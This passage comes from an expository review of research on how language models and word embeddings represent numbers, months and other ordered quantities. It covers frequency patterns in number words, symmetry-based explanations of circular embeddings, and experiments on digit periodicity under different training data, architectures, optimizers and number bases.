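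The direction of the effect agrees with both rules in the table, but the evidence is correlational, as the researchers say. The nine models were trained on four corpora, which provide only four values of α. Even if β had nothing to do with frequency, four corpora would fall into the predicted order one time in 24. The corpora may also differ in how much code or scientific text they contain, and the models may differ in size or tokenizer. A direct test would train one model several times on the same text, changing only how often each number appears.

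### Where the frequencies come from

If the frequencies of number words reflect how people think about numbers, a model that learns from those frequencies may inherit a human number line instead of arriving at one independently. In *The compositional nature of number concepts*, Pajot, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2025) studied the number words from 1 to 99 in a large collection of digitized books in six languages. Frequency fell approximately as 1/n², and the curves for different languages were almost identical, with peaks at the same numbers. Multiples of 10 were at least ten times as common as their neighbours, and multiples of 5 also stood out. 24 was more common than 26, but 36 was more common than 34, although both pairs use the same words for 4 and 6.

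Pajot and colleagues explain the curve by how people mentally construct numbers. In their model, people start from 1 and reach every other number by adding or multiplying, and each operation makes the result less frequent. People can reach 24 quickly by multiplying 4 by 6, but the easiest route to 26 is to add 1 to 25. With three adjustable parameters, the model accounted for 83% of the variation in the logarithm of frequency, but it missed the peaks at multiples of 10. Adding a tendency to round to the nearest ten raised the figure to 96%. Writers used multiples of 5 relatively more often after "about" than after "exactly", which supports this addition.

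A rival explanation is that people simply need small numbers more often. Pajot and colleagues object that this takes the falling frequencies for granted instead of explaining them. But part of the pattern may come from the physical world. In *Evidence for a Low Number Prior in Children's Intuitive Number Sense*, Long and Odic (2025) note that small groups of objects are more common than large ones in natural scenes. They asked 80 children aged five to eight and 20 adults to compare two quantities, one obscured by visual noise. Both groups behaved as if they expected the unclear quantity to be small, and the expectation was no stronger in older children. Experience with objects could have produced this expectation, but language could have too, since five-year-olds have already heard many number words.

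These causes probably reinforce each other. Rinaldi and Marelli trace the way people write about numbers to the approximate number system. To the extent that they are right, the compressed number line in a model trained on human text is partly a copy of the human one, so it is weak evidence that any efficient system would develop such a line.

### From intervals to circles and curves

Frequency describes numbers one at a time. Another explanation starts from pairs of words and how often they appear near each other. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, use it to explain why models arrange months in a circle and years along a curve. Their proof applies to simple word-embedding models such as word2vec:

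1. Give each pair of words an association score, log(P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))). Here P(i) is how common word i is, and P(i, j) is how often the two words appear near each other. The score is zero if they meet as often as chance would predict, and positive if they meet more often.
2. Training adjusts the vectors until the dot product of two words' vectors (multiply matching entries and add up the results) is approximately their score.
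3. Suppose the score depends only on the interval between two months. January and February then have the same score as November and December. In a table of all the scores, each row is the row above it moved along by one place.
4. The vectors that reproduce such a table are made of waves. A month's entries are the cosine and sine of its position in the year, for waves that complete one cycle a year, two cycles, and so on.

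The four seasons make a small example. Suppose each season has a score of 2 with itself, 0 with the seasons next to it, and −2 with the opposite season. Two entries per vector are enough to reproduce these scores:

| Season | Vector |
|---|---|
| Spring | (1.41, 0) |
| Summer | (0, 1.41) |
| Autumn | (−1.41, 0) |
| Winter | (0, −1.41) |

The dot product of spring and summer is 0, and that of spring and autumn is −2, as required. The seasons lie on a circle in the right order, although the method does not specify a circle.

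How quickly association fades with distance determines the strength of each wave. For months and years, Karkada and colleagues found that it fades roughly exponentially. The strength of a wave is then

√(2σ / (1 + σ²k²))

where k is the wave's frequency and σ is the distance over which association fades. Slow waves are the strongest. If σ is half a year, the wave with two cycles a year has about half the strength of the wave with one, and the wave with three cycles has about a third. A plot of the two main directions therefore shows a circle, and the weaker waves add ripples in other directions.

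Years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve. The strongest wave is low for the earliest years and high for the latest, which puts most of them in order. The next wave separates the middle of the period from its two ends and bends the line into an arc. A linear probe can still recover the year, because adding the waves in the right proportions approximates a straight line. The probe's squared error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of waves it uses. This helps explain how a probe can recover a value almost perfectly from a curved line. Embeddings trained on Wikipedia matched the predictions, and the arrangements inside a large language model looked similar.

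Karkada and colleagues mention number lines as another example of an open curve, but they tested the theory on months, years and US states. The theory is hard to reconcile with the frequency explanation, because its association score divides by how common each word is, so small numbers wouldn't be spaced further apart just because they are common. A compressed line would require association to depend on ratios, so that 10 is associated with 20 about as strongly as 400 is with 800. The theory would then produce waves in log n, but only approximately, since its exact results assume evenly spaced items. Measuring the scores for pairs of numbers would show whether they depend on differences or ratios.

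### Months that never appear together

Word vectors for the months can form a circle even without data from text that mentions several months together, such as calendars and date ranges. Karkada and colleagues removed the association scores between months from a table based on English Wikipedia, as if no two months had ever appeared near each other. They left out "May" because it is also a verb. With 1,000 entries per vector, the months still formed a circle in the correct order, and the dot products between the new vectors came close to the removed scores.

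The information survives because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Karkada and colleagues model this by assigning each word a time of year around which it is more common. In this model, two words appear together more often than chance if their times of year are close, whether or not either word is a month. Every seasonal word contributes to the same waves, so removing the 144 entries for pairs of months from a table of 25,000 words makes little difference. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which are not seasonal, did not restore it.

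Numbers could get their order in the same way, from words that appear with small or large quantities. That would fit Rinaldi and Marelli's finding that the appearance of number words together in a sentence explains little of the distance effect.

The proof doesn't cover language models, whose vectors change with context. For example, when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the arrangement of the months' vectors becomes more circular from layer to layer. Karkada and colleagues suggest that language models first learn the same simple statistics as word embeddings and then build on them.

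### Chords and stars

Moving every month along by one is a symmetry because it leaves the association scores unchanged. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the proof to other symmetries. In mathematics, a group is a set of changes that one can combine and undo, and each group has its own basic patterns. For shifts around a circle, these patterns are ordinary waves. If a group of changes leaves the scores unchanged, the vectors are made up of that group's patterns.

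The first new case comes from music. In 371 chorales by Bach, the association between two chords stays roughly the same when both move up or down by the same amount, or when both are turned upside down in a particular way that swaps major and minor. Averaging the association scores over these changes preserved 82% of their variation. The theory predicts that the 12 major and 12 minor chords form two interleaved circles, and the measured vectors matched the predicted ones with an average cosine similarity of 0.98.

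The second case is the night sky, where the relevant changes are rotations of a sphere and the basic patterns are the sphere's equivalents of waves. Storan and colleagues found these patterns in the hidden states of five of seven language models. In word vectors based on just four astronomy books, the match between predicted and actual positions of stars and other objects was much looser, at 0.55.

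These successes make it more plausible that text statistics generally produce such shapes, but they don't show which symmetry applies to numbers. If the scores depend on differences between numbers, adding the same amount to every number would preserve them. If they depend on ratios, multiplying every number by the same factor would preserve them.

### Changing the text that a model learns from

Digit circles can also arise under the theory. A wave of period 10 would be strong if numbers that differ by a multiple of 10 had unusually high scores with each other. To test what such patterns require, Fu and colleagues retrained their 300-million-parameter Transformer on several altered versions of the same web text, then used a linear probe to read the last digit from its number embeddings.

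Some of the changes left the text unchanged but limited which parts of it the model could combine. The researchers cut each passage into windows of a few tokens, or into segments with a limit on how many number tokens each could contain. Other changes replaced the numbers. In the "swapped" version, each text kept its words but received a run of numbers from other documents, in their original order. In the "resampled" version, the researchers drew every number at random, keeping only how common each one was overall.

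| Training text | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Original | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers per segment | 77.2 |
| At most 2 numbers per segment | 53.0 |
| 1 number per segment | 45.0 |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| Windows of 4 tokens | 47.4 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped between texts | 28.8 |
| Numbers resampled at random | About 0 |

A κ of 28.8 corresponds to an accuracy of about 36%, where guessing would give 10%.

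The Fourier spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 were nearly identical in every version, including the resampled one. That version preserved only how often each number occurred, so this must be enough to produce the spikes. A likely reason is that number frequencies peak at round numbers, as Pajot and colleagues found.

The model must be trained on numbers in context for the last digit to be readable. The words around a number are an important source of information about that digit, as the large drop for swapped numbers shows. For example, a price is more likely to end in 9 than a rough estimate is. Other numbers help too, since κ rose from 45.0 to 77.2 as the limit went from one number per segment to eight, but part of that rise may come from ordinary words because segments with more numbers are also longer. The swap may exaggerate the importance of words because it replaces the link between numbers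 and words with a misleading one, such as "417 o'clock", instead of just removing it.

Performance varied with the divisor. With the original text, κ was 96.1 for odd or even, 63.5 for the remainder on division by 5, 34.9 for 4, and close to chance for 3, 7 and 9. The score for 5 seems low, since the last digit determines this remainder. But a linear probe for 5 has to put numbers ending in 2 and 7 into the same class, and it may fail at that even when each digit has a separate region.

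Fu and colleagues also trained the original and resampled models further on sums of numbers with up to six or nine digits. The original model learned much faster. This is consistent with readable digits helping, but the resampled model had never seen a number in a meaningful context, so it lacked much more than readable digits.

### The network and the training method

Fu and colleagues then kept the text fixed and varied the type of network and the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters after each batch of text. They compared AdamW, a standard choice, with the newer Muon.

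| Model | κ for the last digit with Muon | With AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM | Not tested | About 0 |

Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet are both modern networks that carry a running summary of the text. Neither optimizer was best for all the networks, so the effect of changing the optimizer depends on the network's design.

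The LSTM's design also contributed to its failure. A version with four layers did no better than the one with 12. But with residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, κ rose to 39 for the last digit and 85 for odd or even. Transformers have these connections as standard. They give the embeddings a more direct influence on the model's output, which may be why training organizes the embeddings better, though the experiment doesn't establish the reason.

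Two simpler methods scored in between. Word2vec reached a κ of 29.3 for the last digit, and a table of association scores like the one in Karkada's theory reached 27.1. So pairs of nearby words contain some information about the last digit, but a Transformer extracts far more from the same text. Even the Transformer that could use only one number at a time reached 45.0.

As the Transformer trained, the spikes grew steadily and the digits became steadily easier to read. In small networks trained on modular arithmetic, researchers have instead seen such structure appear suddenly, after a long period in which the network only memorized its examples.

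### Learning digits from sums

A model can also learn the digits without ordinary text. Fu and colleagues trained Transformers from scratch on addition problems alone. They trained some on numbers of up to nine digits, which take up several tokens, and others only on problems with sums below 1,000, so that each number was a single token.

With the longer numbers, the probes identified whether a number was odd or even, its remainder on division by 5 and its last digit almost perfectly, regardless of optimizer. With single-token numbers, their accuracy stayed near chance. The single-token models trained with Muon had spikes, but at periods unrelated to 2, 5 or 10. Of the two single-token training runs with AdamW, one learned to solve new sums after a sudden improvement late in training, and the other never did.

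Fu and colleagues explain the difference by the way tokens force a sum to wrap around. Take 417850 + 208375 = 626225, with each number split into two tokens:

| | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 417 | 850 |
| Second number | 208 | 375 |
| Answer | 626 | 225 |

The second tokens add up to 1,225, but no token stands for 1,225. The model has to write 225, the remainder on division by 1,000, and carry 1 to the first token. In general, each token of the answer is

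answer token = (first token + second token + carry) mod 1000

where "mod 1000" means the remainder on division by 1,000. Circles suit this task because 1,225 and 225 fall at the same point on any circle whose period divides 1,000, such as 2, 5 or 10. On a straight line, they are far apart. These models also use the same vectors to read tokens and to choose the next one, so the pressure to get remainders right acts directly on the embeddings.

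The explanation is exact only when the groups of digits line up, as they do here. A tokenizer that groups digits from the left often misaligns them, so the model also has to rearrange the digits.

When a sum fits in a single token, it never wraps around. In 417 + 208 = 625, the model can find the answer by adding distances along a line, by adding angles on circles or by memorizing. The training examples fit ordinary addition and addition that wraps around at 1,000 or 1,111 equally well. Nothing favours one set of periods over another, so what the model learns depends on the optimizer and the random starting values.

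The two groups of models also differed in their data. There are only about 500,000 different single-token sums, and the models saw each one roughly 1,000 times, whereas the supply of longer sums is practically unlimited. Fu and colleagues also tested six-digit addition with two tokenizers, one that splits numbers into groups of three digits and one that gives most numbers up to six digits a token of their own. Only the first tokenizer led to the spikes and readable digits. This makes the difference in data a less likely explanation, although the second tokenizer also has about a thousand times as many number tokens, each with its own vector to learn.

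### Other bases

If wraparound determines the periods, changing the number base should change them. Fu and colleagues trained models on sums of six-digit numbers in bases 10, 15 and 16.

| Base | Remainders that probes could read |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2, 5 and 10 |
| 15 | 3, 5 and 15 |
| 16 | None |

In base 10, a digit's remainders on division by 2 and 5 identify it. For example, 7 is the only odd digit that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. A model can therefore work out the last digit of a sum by finding the sum's remainders on division by 2 and 5. In base 15, the corresponding divisors are 3 and 5. The periods 2, 5 and 10 in ordinary models thus reflect the human choice of base 10.

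Base 16 offers no such division, because 16 is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 and any two of its factors greater than 1 share a divisor. Fu and colleagues argue that the model therefore gains nothing from learning the smaller remainders. This can't be the whole explanation, because periods of 2 and 16 would still be useful. The last digits of two numbers determine whether their sum is odd or even, and addition in base 16 still wraps around. That no remainder is readable in base 16 suggests that being able to split the problem matters more to training than wraparound alone.

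Neither ordinary text in the small models nor addition in base 10 explains all the structure in the largest models. Probes could read the remainders after division by 7 and by 9 from the embeddings of DeepSeek-V3, with a κ of 92.0 for 9. Both remainders stayed near chance in the 300-million-parameter Transformer. DeepSeek-V3 is more than 2,000 times as large and was trained on different data, and no experiment has yet separated the effects of size and data.
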